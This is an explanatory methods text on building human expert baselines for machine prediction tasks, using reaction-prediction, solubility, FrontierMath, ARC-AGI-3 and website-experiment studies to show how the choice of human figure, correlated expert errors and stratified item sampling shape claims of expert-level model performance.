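# Human expert baselines for machine prediction tasks: choosing test items, scoring near misses and reporting expert-level claims

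## What a human expert baseline is, and the eighty-reaction study

A human expert baseline measures how well people trained in a field answer the same prediction questions as a machine-learning model. Without one, researchers cannot support a claim such as "the model predicts reactions as well as a chemist". Researchers give the people and the model the same questions, mark both sets of answers in the same way and compare the totals. The main difficulty is in the choices this leaves open, such as which questions to ask and how to score near misses, because these can determine whether the people or the model scores higher.

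In a *prediction task*, a person or model is given a fixed kind of input and predicts an output that someone can check, such as the molecule a chemical reaction will produce. An *item* is one question from the task that both the model and a *panel* of experts answer. Graders mark every response against the *recorded answer*, which is the one in the dataset, even where the dataset is wrong. The usual score is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of items on which the first answer matches the recorded one. Many models produce a ranked list of answers, and *top-k accuracy* is the share of items on which the recorded answer is among the first k.

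### Why a model's accuracy is not enough

A model that gets 70% of its items right may have done badly on an easy task or well on a hard one. The score is hard to interpret partly because the scores for random guessing and perfect prediction vary between tasks. Random guessing gets 50% on yes-or-no questions but almost nothing when the answer can be any molecule. Mistakes in the recorded answers keep even a perfect predictor below 100%, usually by an unknown amount.

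The choice of items matters more. Schwaller, Laino and colleagues (2018), in *Molecular Transformer*, reported 90.4% top-1 accuracy for the model of the same name on a standard set of patent reactions. Sabanza Gil, Bran and colleagues (2023), in *Holistic chemical evaluation reveals pitfalls in reaction prediction models*, later trained the same kind of model on a broader collection of reactions from patents and academic journals. It scored 71.9% on their main test, but the same trained model scored 26.7% on a test made up of unusually heavy product molecules. A reader might think reaction prediction almost solved after seeing only the 90.4%, or nearly hopeless for machines after seeing only the 26.7%.

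A human panel that works through the same items as a model gives the reader a reference point for the model's score. If chemists average 48% on a set of reactions, a model's 69% on that set is a strong result, whatever the model would have scored on other reactions. But different items are hard for people and for software. A low human score shows that the items are hard for people, and sometimes it shows only that they come from branches of chemistry in which the panel never works.

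### Reaction prediction for non-chemists

Reaction prediction is the task of naming the major product of a chemical reaction from its reactants and reagents. The *reactants* are the molecules whose atoms end up in the product. The *reagents* are other substances the reaction needs, such as solvents and catalysts, which normally contribute no atoms to the product. A reaction often yields a mixture, and the *major product* is its main component. For example, acetic acid and ethanol (the reactants), warmed with a little sulfuric acid (a reagent), give ethyl acetate (the major product).

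The molecules in drug patents are larger than those in the reactions any chemistry student knows, and they have several places where a reaction could start. The outcome can also depend on a separate substance in the flask. *Predicting Organic Reaction Outcomes with Weisfeiler-Lehman Network* (Jin, Coley and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a carbon atom in an amide, a common chemical group, loses its bond to a neighbouring atom. This would be very unlikely without the reagent borohydride in the flask. A predictor that used only information about the amide and its surroundings would fail to predict the broken bond.

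Datasets mostly store molecules as SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol is CCO: two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. One molecule can have several spellings. CC(=O)OCC and CCOC(C)=O are both ethyl acetate, so a grader who compared the raw text would mark a correct answer wrong. Software such as the open-source toolkit RDKit solves this by rewriting every spelling into one standard, or canonical, form. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, build that step into their top-1 accuracy, which amounts to:

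$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of items } i \text{ for which } c(p_i) = c(r_i)}{N}$$

N is the total number of items, pᵢ is the predicted product for item i, rᵢ is the recorded product, and c is the rewriting step. Missing answers and text that doesn't represent a valid molecule count as wrong and are included in N.

A *reaction template* is the part of a reaction that software keeps when it extracts only the bonds that change and the atoms close to them. The ethyl acetate example reduces to something like "an acid group meets an alcohol group, and the two join with the loss of water", a pattern that many other reactions fit. A template's *popularity* is the number of training reactions that fit it, and this varies widely. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted 140,000 templates from a database of one million reactions, an average of about seven reactions per template,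 so a large share of the templates must be rare.

Most of the open data comes from patents. Daniel Lowe, then at Cambridge, used software to extract reactions from the text of US patents. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates and faulty entries, leaving about 480,000 reactions, and set aside 40,000 of these for testing. Later papers call this set USPTO-480K, after the United States Patent and Trademark Office. It leaves out stereochemistry (the three-dimensional handedness of molecules), which makes the task easier than the one chemists face at work. It also has the biases of its source. In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, a review of work up to September 2026, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) note that patents record what inventors chose to disclose, so failed reactions are scarce and the written procedures can be incomplete.

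### The study of 2017

Jin and colleagues at MIT built a model that works without templates. It treats molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. One neural network scores every pair of atoms by how likely the bond between them is to change. The program takes the six highest-scoring pairs and lists the combinations of bond changes that valence rules allow, which gives about 60 candidate products per reaction. A second network then ranks the candidates. On the full test set, the recorded product was among the candidates for 89.8% of reactions, which was the highest accuracy the ranking could have reached. The second network ranked the recorded product first for 79.6% of reactions.

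To measure human performance, the group sorted test reactions into eight bins by template popularity, from very common patterns to very rare ones, and drew ten at random from each bin. Ten chemists then predicted the product of each of the 80 reactions, given the reactants. This produced 800 human answers, and each reaction counted for 1.25 percentage points of a chemist's score.

Eight of the ten had what the paper calls rich experience in organic chemistry. They scored 56.3, 50.0, 40.0, 63.8, 66.3, 65.0, 40.0 and 58.8%. The other two, graduate students in chemical engineering who used organic chemistry regularly but had less formal training in it, scored 25.0 and 16.3%. The mean of all ten scores was 48.2%, and the model scored 69.1%.

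These ten scores come from the paper's appendix. They produce the published mean, unlike those in the main text's table, which has 72.0 in place of the first 40.0. They count only exact matches, although the group also tried giving half a point for a near miss. With 80 items, a score in the middle of the range is uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

The participants' scores varied widely. The top and bottom scores were 50 points apart, and the eight experienced chemists alone differed by as much as 26 points. Whether a model matches "a chemist" therefore depends on which chemist it is compared with. According to the appendix figures, the model outscored all ten people, but it beat the best of them by less than three points, or about two reactions out of 80.

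### Two sequels

A year later, the same group published *A graph-convolutional neural network model for the prediction of chemical reactivity* (Coley, Jin and colleagues, 2018), which raised top-1 accuracy on the full test set to 85.6% and reported a second human comparison. The comparison had eleven participants, from graduate students to professors (Schwaller and colleagues give the number as 12), and 80 questions, again ten from each of eight rarity groups. The paper describes the model as performing at the level of an expert chemist, but warns that the human study "is a small-scale qualitative comparison and should be treated as such".

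Coley and colleagues suggest that people find the test hard because its questions cover so many kinds of reaction that doing well takes esoteric knowledge. Most people, they say, can recall only the common reaction types and some general trends, whereas a model can draw on hundreds of thousands of past examples. This seems right, and it means the test mainly measures breadth of knowledge. A process chemist who has spent twenty years on one family of reactions may predict those better than any model and still score 50% on this test.

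Schwaller and colleagues then tested their own model, the Molecular Transformer, on the 80 reactions from the second study. It treats prediction as translation from the SMILES text of the reactants and reagents to the SMILES text of the product. It scored 87.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best human and 72.5% for the graph model from Coley and colleagues. Unlike the graph model's input, the Molecular Transformer's input did not identify which molecules were reagents.

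| Study | Panel | Human score on the 80 items | Model on the 80 items | Model on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 10 people | 48.2% (mean) | 69.1% | 79.6% |
| Coley and colleagues | 11 people | 76.5% (best) | 72.5% | 85.6% |
| Schwaller and colleagues | the panel of the second study | 76.5% (best) | 87.5% | 88.6% |

The two right-hand columns differ because the 80 items contain far more rare chemistry than the full test set. Both graph models scored at least ten points lower on the 80 items than on the full set, while the Molecular Transformer scored about one point lower. With so few items, this difference is only suggestive, but it agrees with a result on the full test set, where the Molecular Transformer's lead over the graph model grew as the templates became rarer.

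The human column switches from a mean score to a best score, which changes how the 2018 graph model compares with people. The model looks expert next to a typical participant, but it scored four points below the best one. The Molecular Transformer did pass the best participant, by eleven points.

### Reaction prediction in 2026

Those model scores are now out of date. *RxnNano* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.1% top-1 accuracy on USPTO-480K for a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to train on a single graphics card. The earlier models in the paper's comparison score between 86.3% and 91.3%. Kumar and colleagues cite a higher figure, 97.5%, for ReactionT5, but caution that it comes from the developers' own benchmark settings. Even when two papers use a dataset of the same name, choices such as how to remove duplicates or whether to mark which molecules are reagents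 can shift a score.

General-purpose language models can now predict the products of many reactions without special training. Aneesh and colleagues tested three of them on 5,000 reactions from USPTO-50k, a smaller patent set. Claude Opus 5 named the recorded product for 78.7%, GPT-6-Astra for 63.0% and Kimi K3 for 57.4%. An open model with 27 billion parameters, which the group had trained on 40,000 reactions from the same dataset, did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5, at 79.6%.

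Some of the errors in that test come from the dataset. USPTO-50k often omits the substance that drives a reaction. Given an oxidation with no oxidising agent listed, Kimi K3 typically answered that no reaction would occur, and lost the point. A model trained on the dataset learns which substance is usually missing. A chemist seeing the question for the first time would have the same problem as Kimi K3, so a human panel's score on these items would partly measure how familiar the chemists were with the way the dataset records reactions.

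High scores on patent reactions also depend on the chemistry being familiar. In *Mechanistic Reaction Prediction via Discrete Flow Matching on Graph-Structured Electron Occupation*, Nguyen, Susanu and colleagues (2026) made new splits of USPTO-480K in which the test set contained either heavier products than the training data or a type of reaction absent from it. The models they compared did about equally well on ordinary test reactions. On the heavy molecules, models that generate the whole product as SMILES did clearly worse than those that edit the reactants, and the Molecular Transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the molecules got larger.

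A related task, predicting whether a reaction will work at all, is still hard for language models. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested models on unpublished results from their company's laboratory, using 80 reactions from each of eight classes, half of which had worked. Each prompt gave the reactants, the intended product and the conditions. A logistic regression, a simple statistical method, beat every language model in every class, except Claude Opus 5 on Buchwald-Hartwig coupling. The regression had the advantage of training on the company's internal data, but the result still shows a weakness that patent benchmarks cannot. Nearly all reactions in patents worked, so those benchmarks test only whether a model can predict the product. People call both tasks "reaction prediction", but a model can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other.

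The 2026 papers compare models with other models or, in the last case, with a regression, so they include no human scores. The model accuracy of 94.1% is not comparable with the best chemist's 76.5% from the older work, because the first figure comes from 40,000 ordinary patent reactions and the second from 80 reactions that overrepresent rare ones. The fair comparison on those 80 reactions is still the one from 2018, in which the model outscored the chemists.

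### The decisions in every such study

Anyone who runs a human expert baseline has to settle the following, and anyone who judges one should look for the answers:

1. Which human figure to set against the model: the average, the best participant or one answer pooled from the whole panel.
2. Which items to draw, in what mix of common and rare, and how to check their recorded answers.
3. Whom to recruit, and how closely their time, tools and information should match what the model gets.
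4. What to do with an answer that is close to the recorded one.
5. How to compute the uncertainty when the panel has ten people and the test has 80 items.
6. How to word the claim.

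## Choosing the human figure: average, best or pooled expert

One set of human answers can produce several human scores, and a model may score above some of them and below others. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI brought about forty strong mathematicians and mathematics students to MIT to try questions from FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard problems. Working in eight teams, they had four and a half hours for 23 questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19% of the questions and the best teams about 26%. For 35% of the questions, at least one team found the answer. The model o4-mini solved 22%, which was above the average team's score but below the best teams' score and the combined score of all eight.

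### Five human figures

Suppose J experts each answer the same N items. Let $a_{ij}$ be expert j's answer to item i, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if that answer matches the recorded answer $r_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Expert j's top-1 accuracy is then

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ij}$$

"The human score" can then mean any of the following.

| Human figure | Formula | What a model shows by scoring higher |
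|---|---|---|
| Mean of the panel | $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j s_j$ | It does better than these experts do on average |
| Median member | $\mathrm{median}_j\ s_j$ | It does better than at least half of these experts |
| Best member | $\max_j\ s_j$ | It does better than every one of these experts |
| Best attempt on each item | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j x_{ij}$ | It solves more items than the whole panel solved between them |
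| Pooled answer | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [\,g(a_{i1},\dots,a_{iJ}) = r_i\,]$ | It does better than the panel's combined answers |

In the last formula, g is the pooling rule, such as a majority vote, and the term in square brackets equals 1 when the pooled answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. If the answers are numbers, researchers usually score them by the size of the error. The best member is then the one with the smallest error, and g is usually the median.

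The median member of a panel is the person whose total score falls in the middle. The median answer is worked out separately for each item, so it may come from a different person each time. The two are easy to confuse but can differ enormously, as the solubility survey below shows.

The figures can differ widely. If three experts answer three items and each misses a different one, the mean and the best member both score 67%, but a majority vote gets all three items right. If instead each expert gets only one item right, a different one for each expert, and the other two give the same wrong answer to that item, the mean drops to 33% and the majority vote to zero. Taking the best attempt on each item gives 100% in both cases.

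The mean expert score suits the claim that a model does as well as experts typically do, although a few weak experts can lower it. The median is less sensitive to them. In the 2017 reaction study, the median was 53% and the mean was 48%.

Both figures depend on who took part and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on visual puzzles, comes with a warning that its averages show how a paid online worker "will typically do at the given pay rate". Different pay or more time pressure might have changed the averages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, notes that some developers' reports place a model "above human average" without clearly defining how expert the humans were.

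Some panels have only one member, so the mean, median and best scores are identical. In 2015, researchers announced that their image classifier was the first to surpass human-level performance, then defined as an error rate of 5.1%. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, that number came from a single annotator who had trained on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. The book adds that the best human labeller's error falls below 1.3% once the dog categories are removed, so "human-level performance" on this test depended in good part on the ability to tell dog breeds apart.

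### Why the choice must precede the results

The right figure depends on the claim. If a model would replace one chemist's guess, it should be compared with the experts' mean or median score. If it would replace a committee, it should be compared with their pooled answer. A claim that a model outperforms the best people requires a comparison with the best expert, who needs to be tested more thoroughly than the rest.

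Researchers who choose the human figure after seeing the scores can usually find one that supports the conclusion they hoped for. In the MIT competition, an enthusiast could have accurately quoted the 19% and a sceptic the 35%. Epoch AI published both numbers and argued that human performance on these questions was probably between 20% and 30%, because the 35% gave the humans "multiple shots on goal" while the model had one attempt at each question. This seems sensible, but Epoch AI still made the judgement after the results were in.

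The study plan should name the main human figure before any expert sees an item. The others can go in a table next to it. If the main figure is a pooled answer, the plan also needs the exact pooling rule, including how to handle ties. Ties are a serious problem in reaction prediction, since ten chemists given a rare reaction may well draw ten different molecules.

The plan should also specify how many attempts the model gets. Comparing the best of eight human attempts with a single model run favours the humans, and comparing one chemist with a majority vote over fifty model runs favours the model. Either comparison can be useful, but the reader has to know which one it is.

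### How much luck there is in the best score

The top scorer in any panel was probably lucky as well as good, so the best member's score probably overstates their skill.

Imagine ten equally skilled chemists, each of whom would get 55% of items right in the long run. That is about the average of the experienced chemists in 2017. On a test of 80 items their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

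$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{80}} \approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Since 1.54 × 5.6 is about 8.6, the top scorer should get roughly 63.6%, even though nobody on the panel is any better than 55%.

The excess grows with the size of the panel, from 3.1 points with two experts to 6.5 with five and 10.4 with twenty. A bigger panel therefore gives the model a higher score to beat, even if its chemists are no better. Halving the excess takes four times as many items, or 320.

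This can easily reverse the result of a comparison. A model with a true accuracy of 60% is better than all ten of these chemists, but on 80 items it would score below the top scorer about 70% of the time.

The calculation assumes that each expert's luck is independent of the others', which isn't quite true. All ten answer the same items, and an item from an obscure area of chemistry is hard for all of them. This shared difficulty makes their scores rise and fall together, so one expert is less likely to score far above the rest. If ρ is the correlation between any two experts' results across items, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, it would be about 6 points instead of 8.6.

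Real experts also differ in skill. The scores of the eight experienced chemists in 2017 had a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, about twice what chance alone would produce, so skill probably explains most of the top chemist's lead. Some of the lead was luck, but a single test can't show how much.

The bias always favours the humans. This makes the Molecular Transformer's lead over the best chemist more convincing, because the model beat an inflated score. The 2018 graph model's four-point shortfall against the same chemist is weak evidence that anyone on the panel was better than the model. Under the independence assumption, luck alone would put the top scorer of eleven equally skilled chemists eight or nine points above their true level.

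To avoid overstating the best expert's accuracy, researchers can use half of the items to identify that expert and the other half to measure their accuracy, or they can retest the top scorer on new items. The second score isn't used to choose the expert, so selection doesn't inflate it. These methods require a smaller test or a second session, and few studies seem to have used them.

Another option is to stop using the top scores, as the ARC Prize Foundation did in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. At first it used the second-best player's action count for each level. In at least one level, though, an early choice made without enough information could put the lowest action count out of reach. The foundation switched to the median player for this reason, according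 to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Together with a second scoring change, this raised human and AI scores by only half a percentage point.

The "median player" on a level is the median only of the people who completed it, because *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) leaves everyone else out of the ranking. In one game, 2 of the 12 players reached the end, so the human figure for its last level describes two unusually successful people. The figure is therefore harder for a model to beat than its name suggests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this figure on 96% of levels. Its lead over the median person would have been larger if the people who gave up had also counted.

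### The best attempt on each item

The highest of the five figures gives the panel credit for an item if any member got it right. No single person performs at this level, so the figure is suited only to judging whether an item is within human reach. *H-ARC* calls this measure competence and separates it from average performance.

ARC Prize claims that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people, out of a panel of about ten for most games, completed each game. The foundation published all 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. The 100% figure therefore does not mean that an ordinary person would finish every game.

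The 100% is also true by construction, because the foundation removed or revised games that people found too hard. That is a reasonable way to build a benchmark of solvable puzzles, but it means the 100% reflects how the foundation chose the games and can't be treated as a measured result when comparing it with a model's score.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, uses the same kind of human figure. In each of eight tasks, a model or a human expert chooses which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carries them out on one graphics processor for up to 40 hours of computing. The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If the experts needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2.

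Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the human baseline. In the detailed method, they take the least computing that any expert needed to reach each score level, so the baseline can switch from one expert to another partway through a task. The models' multipliers, by contrast, are averages over six runs per task.

The comparison sets the humans' best against the models' average, which biases the result against the models. Claude Opus 5.5 still came out ahead, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its lead over a typical expert would have been larger. The choice of human figure matters more for a model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84. It was slightly below the experts' best but may well have matched or beaten a typical expert. These results therefore probably give too late a date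 for when models caught up with human researchers, at least on tasks of this kind.

If the bar is the best expert attempt, a model is declared expert-level too late, and the delay grows with the spread in the experts' scores. With three equally skilled people on a task, the best attempt should lie about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and Jaffe and Sherburn report large variance in human performance. One argument for their choice is that two or three attempts are too few for a stable average, since one expert who took a wrong approach would badly distort it. But using the best attempt also sets a higher bar on tasks that more experts attempted, simply because there were more attempts.

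### Pooled answers: the solubility survey

A pooled estimate is often more accurate than nearly every panel member's own estimate, because people err in different directions and some of their errors cancel. In the clearest example from chemistry, *Can human experts predict solubility better than computers?* (Boobier, Osbourn and Mitchell, 2017), chemists estimated the solubility in water of 25 drug-like molecules, and ten machine-learning algorithms were given the same molecules.

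Boobier and colleagues sent out 229 invitations and received 22 sets of answers. One came from a self-described software developer who had given every solubility to five decimal places. They took this as a sign of computer use and excluded the answers, which were almost exactly as accurate as the best algorithm's. Of the remaining 21 people, 17 estimated solubility for all 25 molecules and four for only some. "Expert" was a broad term here, since nine of the 22 respondents were students, five of them undergraduates.

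Participants could consult a list of 75 other molecules with their measured solubilities, which also served as training data for the algorithms. The survey mistakenly used an earlier draft of this list, with noticeably different values for six molecules. When the group retrained the algorithms on the draft, the results hardly changed.

Chemists express solubility on a logarithmic scale, on which an error of one unit means being wrong by a factor of ten. Boobier and colleagues measured accuracy by the *root mean squared error*, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. Someone who guessed the average solubility for every molecule would score about 1.8. Because the laboratory measurements are uncertain, even an excellent predictor might not get below 0.6 or 0.7.

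The group could not know in advance which expert or which algorithm would do best. Before looking at the results, they therefore chose two pooled answers for the main comparison, the experts' median for each molecule and the algorithms' median. They compared the best individuals later and labelled that comparison as after the fact.

| Figure (error in log units, lower is better) | Experts | Algorithms |
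|---|---|---|
| Pooled answer (chosen in advance) | 1.087 | 1.140 |
| Best member | 0.942 | 0.985 |
| Median member | between about 1.66 and 1.96 | 1.23 |
| Worst member | 3.020 | 1.813 |

The experts' pooled answer was slightly better, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up more than half the time (p = 0.576). The best expert and the best algorithm were closer still (p = 0.970). With only 25 molecules, the survey could have missed a real difference, and showing that two predictors are equally good requires an equivalence test.

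The original paper does not include the row for the median member, but it follows from the published results. Eight of the 17 complete sets had errors well below 1.8, four were within 0.15 of it and five were worse. The median expert, ranked ninth, was therefore in the middle group and did about as well as someone who wrote down the same average number 25 times. The median algorithm did much better.

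Boobier and colleagues concluded that experts and algorithms predict solubility "essentially equally well". This holds for the pooled answers and for the best individuals, but not for the typical individual. They acknowledge that nine of the ten algorithms were useful predictors, compared with about half of the people, and that pooling may hide this difference. A company that would otherwise ask one randomly chosen chemist from this panel should use an algorithm instead. If it can ask twenty chemists and take the median, these data give it no reason to prefer either method.

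The survey also shows why the median is a good pooling rule for numbers. Nearly all the solubilities were negative on the logarithmic scale, so participants had to type a minus sign, and some forgot. Three estimates were clearly missing the sign, five more were doubtful, and one participant reported making the mistake at least once. A chemist who means −4 and types 4 shifts the estimate for that molecule by eight units. Reversing the suspicious signs cut the worst expert's error from 3.020 to 2.313 and moved the median participant into the group of clearly useful predictors. The error of the pooled median changed only from 1.087 to 1.083, whereas every slip would have shifted a pooled mean.

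### When experts share their mistakes

Pooling fails when everyone makes the same mistake. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, found a case of this among people who run experiments on websites. In these experiments, a company shows some visitors one version of a page and the rest another, and counts which version leads to more purchases or sign-ups. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience guessed the winner in each of 50 pairs of pages from real experiments. The older and newer versions had each won in half of the pairs.

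The fifteen experts got 48.5% right, no better than chance, and their majority vote got 24 out of 50. Their confident guesses were no better, at 49.3%. But they agreed with one another far more often than chance would predict. Pairs of experts averaged 0.53 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For evenly split two-way choices, that means giving the same answer about three times out of four.

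Dooskin's explanation is that practitioners have learned the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page, and that it doesn't predict what visitors do. The study comes from a company that sells AI predictions of these experiments, so the company benefits from a low human score. With 50 items, the experts' true accuracy could be somewhat above or below chance, and the agreement between them is the firmer finding.

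It is possible to work out how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Suppose that each expert estimates a number with a random error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of J such estimates has the variance

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\left[1+(J-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of n fully independent experts would have the variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number of independent experts*:

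$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits it to Kish (1965). The effective number of experts equals the panel size when ρ is 0 and falls to one when ρ is 1. In the website study ρ was 0.54, so the fifteen experts were equivalent to 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or about 1.8, independent experts. Recruiting more would have added little, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ, about 1.85 here, as J grows. Five experts would already have been equivalent to 1.6.

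Dooskin calculated ρ from the experts' answers, whether right or wrong, so a low effective number of experts shows only that the extra experts added little. A panel of perfect experts would also agree on everything and count as one person, but its pooled answer would be flawless. Judging the accuracy of a panel's shared opinion requires checking it against the recorded answers.

Pooling a model's answers also does not guarantee a better score, because the answers may not be independent. When Dooskin had a language model vote 16 times on each pair of pages, the votes carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Two models also agreed with each other (κ = 0.74) far more than either agreed with the real outcomes (κ about 0.2).

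A panel should include experts with different training and experience, because ten people from one research group may improve the pooled answer only as much as two or three independent experts would. They should also answer alone. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) cites earlier evidence that people's predictions become more alike once they can see each other's, and that this can make the pooled answer worse. It also helps to report ρ along with any pooled score. Boobier and colleagues did not report ρ, but the gap between their pooled answer and their median member suggests that much of the chemists' error was independent.

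### Putting the figures on one scale

Most studies report only one or two of the five figures, which makes it hard to compare models with people across tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to get round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining the results of many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a common scale. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

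The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended the method to people by entering groups of humans into the database as if they were models. On technical and scientific benchmarks, average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of domain experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, then the strongest model in the database, scored 2.81, between domain experts and committees of domain experts.

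The order looks right, but it is based on very little data. The lab says that most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with very different time limits and incentives. The order also depends on which benchmarks are included. The lab left out 8 of its 38, mainly tests of common sense, which are easy for people and have been hard for machines. With those included, average humans ranked above the experts.

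The upper tiers also mix different human figures under one name. The position of the top performers on the scale is based on two people, a champion at a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The position of the committee of experts is based on two numbers. One is the 35% from the MIT competition, which counts the best attempt on each item. The other is how often finance experts agreed with one another, which isn't a measure of accuracy. Neither is a pooled answer, so the gap between "expert" and "committee" can't be taken as the benefit of asking a committee.

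## Drawing test items by difficulty and checking their recorded answers

The mix of easy and hard items in a test can change the gap between a model and a panel of experts as much as the choice of human score can. Suppose that 90% of the reactions chemists meet in practice are of common types and 10% are rare. A model correctly predicts 90% of the common reactions and 50% of the rare ones, while the experts correctly predict 60% and 50%. On a test with this natural mix, the model scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86% and the experts score 59%, a gap of 27 points. On a test with equal numbers of common and rare reactions, the model scores 70% and the experts score 55%, a gap of 15 points.

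If the model got only 20% of the rare reactions right, it would tie with the experts at 55% on the second test but still lead by 24 points on the first. A reader who saw only the total scores could conclude that the model had just matched the experts or that it was far better than them, depending on the test.

The remedy, taken from survey statistics, is to divide the items into *strata*, groups of items similar in difficulty or rarity, and draw a fixed number at random from each. Researchers can then report a score for each stratum and combine the scores in whatever proportions the claim requires.

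### The procedure

1. **Define the population.** Write down which items the claim covers, such as all single-product reactions in US patents granted in a given period.
2. **Choose a measure of difficulty.** It should not depend on the answers of the panel or of the model under test.
3. **Cut the strata.** Fix the boundaries before anyone sees a score, and note what share of the population falls in each stratum.
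4. **Set the number of items per stratum.**
5. **Draw at random.** Draw some spare items for each stratum at the same time, in a fixed order.
6. **Audit the recorded answers.** Replace an unusable item with the next spare from its stratum.
7. **Freeze the test.** Save a dated copy. From then on, nobody adds, drops or edits an item.

Steps 2 and 6 are the hardest to carry out without helping one side.

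### How many items to draw from each stratum

Let $W_h$ be the share of the population in stratum h, $n_h$ the number of items drawn from it, and $\hat{A}_h$ the share of those items that a model or an expert gets right. The *reweighted accuracy* estimates the score on the natural mix, whatever mix the test contains:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_h W_h \hat{A}_h$$

If $A_h$ is the true accuracy in stratum h, and each stratum contains far more items than the test draws from it, the variance is approximately

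$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}) \approx \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{A_h(1-A_h)}{n_h}$$

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true accuracy. Each stratum contributes one term to the variance, and that term shrinks as the stratum gets more items. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on choosing which items to label, also gives the reduction in variance from adding one more item to a stratum, which is $W_h^2 A_h(1-A_h)/[n_h(n_h+1)]$ in the notation used here. An extra item therefore reduces the variance only slightly in a stratum that already has many.

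*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the test as it has of the population. *Equal allocation* gives every stratum the same number of items. *Neyman allocation* minimises the variance of the reweighted accuracy for a fixed total number of items. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it by minimising a sum of terms $a_h/n_h$ while the $n_h$ add up to a fixed number. The sum is smallest when the derivatives of all the terms are equal, so $n_h$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_h}$, which here is $W_h\sqrt{A_h(1-A_h)}$. Large strata therefore get more items, and so do strata where the accuracy is near 50%.

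For the model in the opening example, a test of 80 items gives these standard errors:

| Common and rare items | Natural-mix score | Score on rare items alone |
|---|---|---|
| 72 and 8 (proportional) | 3.6 points | 17.7 points |
| 68 and 12 (Neyman) | 3.6 points | 14.4 points |
| 60 and 20 | 3.7 points | 11.2 points |
| 40 and 40 (equal) | 4.3 points | 7.9 points |

A simple random draw of 80 items, with no strata, would give 3.9 points for the natural mix. Equal allocation is therefore worse than no stratification for the overall score, but it is the only one of these designs that measures performance on rare reactions reasonably well. The 60 and 20 split looks like the best compromise because it loses almost no overall precision and still yields a usable score for the rare stratum.

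Neyman allocation offers little benefit here, and it requires the accuracy in each stratum, which must be guessed before the test. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) found that poor guesses can make it less precise than a simple random draw, and recommends proportional allocation as the default. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, stratifying made the estimate about ten times as efficient on one dataset and brought no gain on another. Stratifying helps most when the model is nearly always right in some strata and nearly always wrong in others. When accuracy is the same in every stratum, proportional allocation gains nothing over a simple random draw, as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) proves.

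A human baseline uses one set of items to measure both the model and the experts, and strata that suit the model may help little in measuring the experts. The experts in the example score 60% and 50% in the two strata. These scores are so close that the proportional design and the simple random draw both give a standard error of 5.5 points for an individual expert. Fogliato and colleagues form their strata from predictions of the model's own accuracy, which is sensible for measuring one model, but there is no reason to expect the same strata to make a chemist's score more precise.

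### What equal allocation did to the reaction scores

The two studies of chemists used equal allocation across their eight rarity groups. The accuracy of Jin and colleagues' model fell from 79.6% on ordinary test reactions to 69.1% on the 80 items, and that of Coley and colleagues' model fell from 85.6% to 72.5%. These drops are about 2.3 and 3.3 times the standard error for 80 ordinary test reactions, so chance is unlikely to explain them, and most of the difference must come from the mix of rarity groups.

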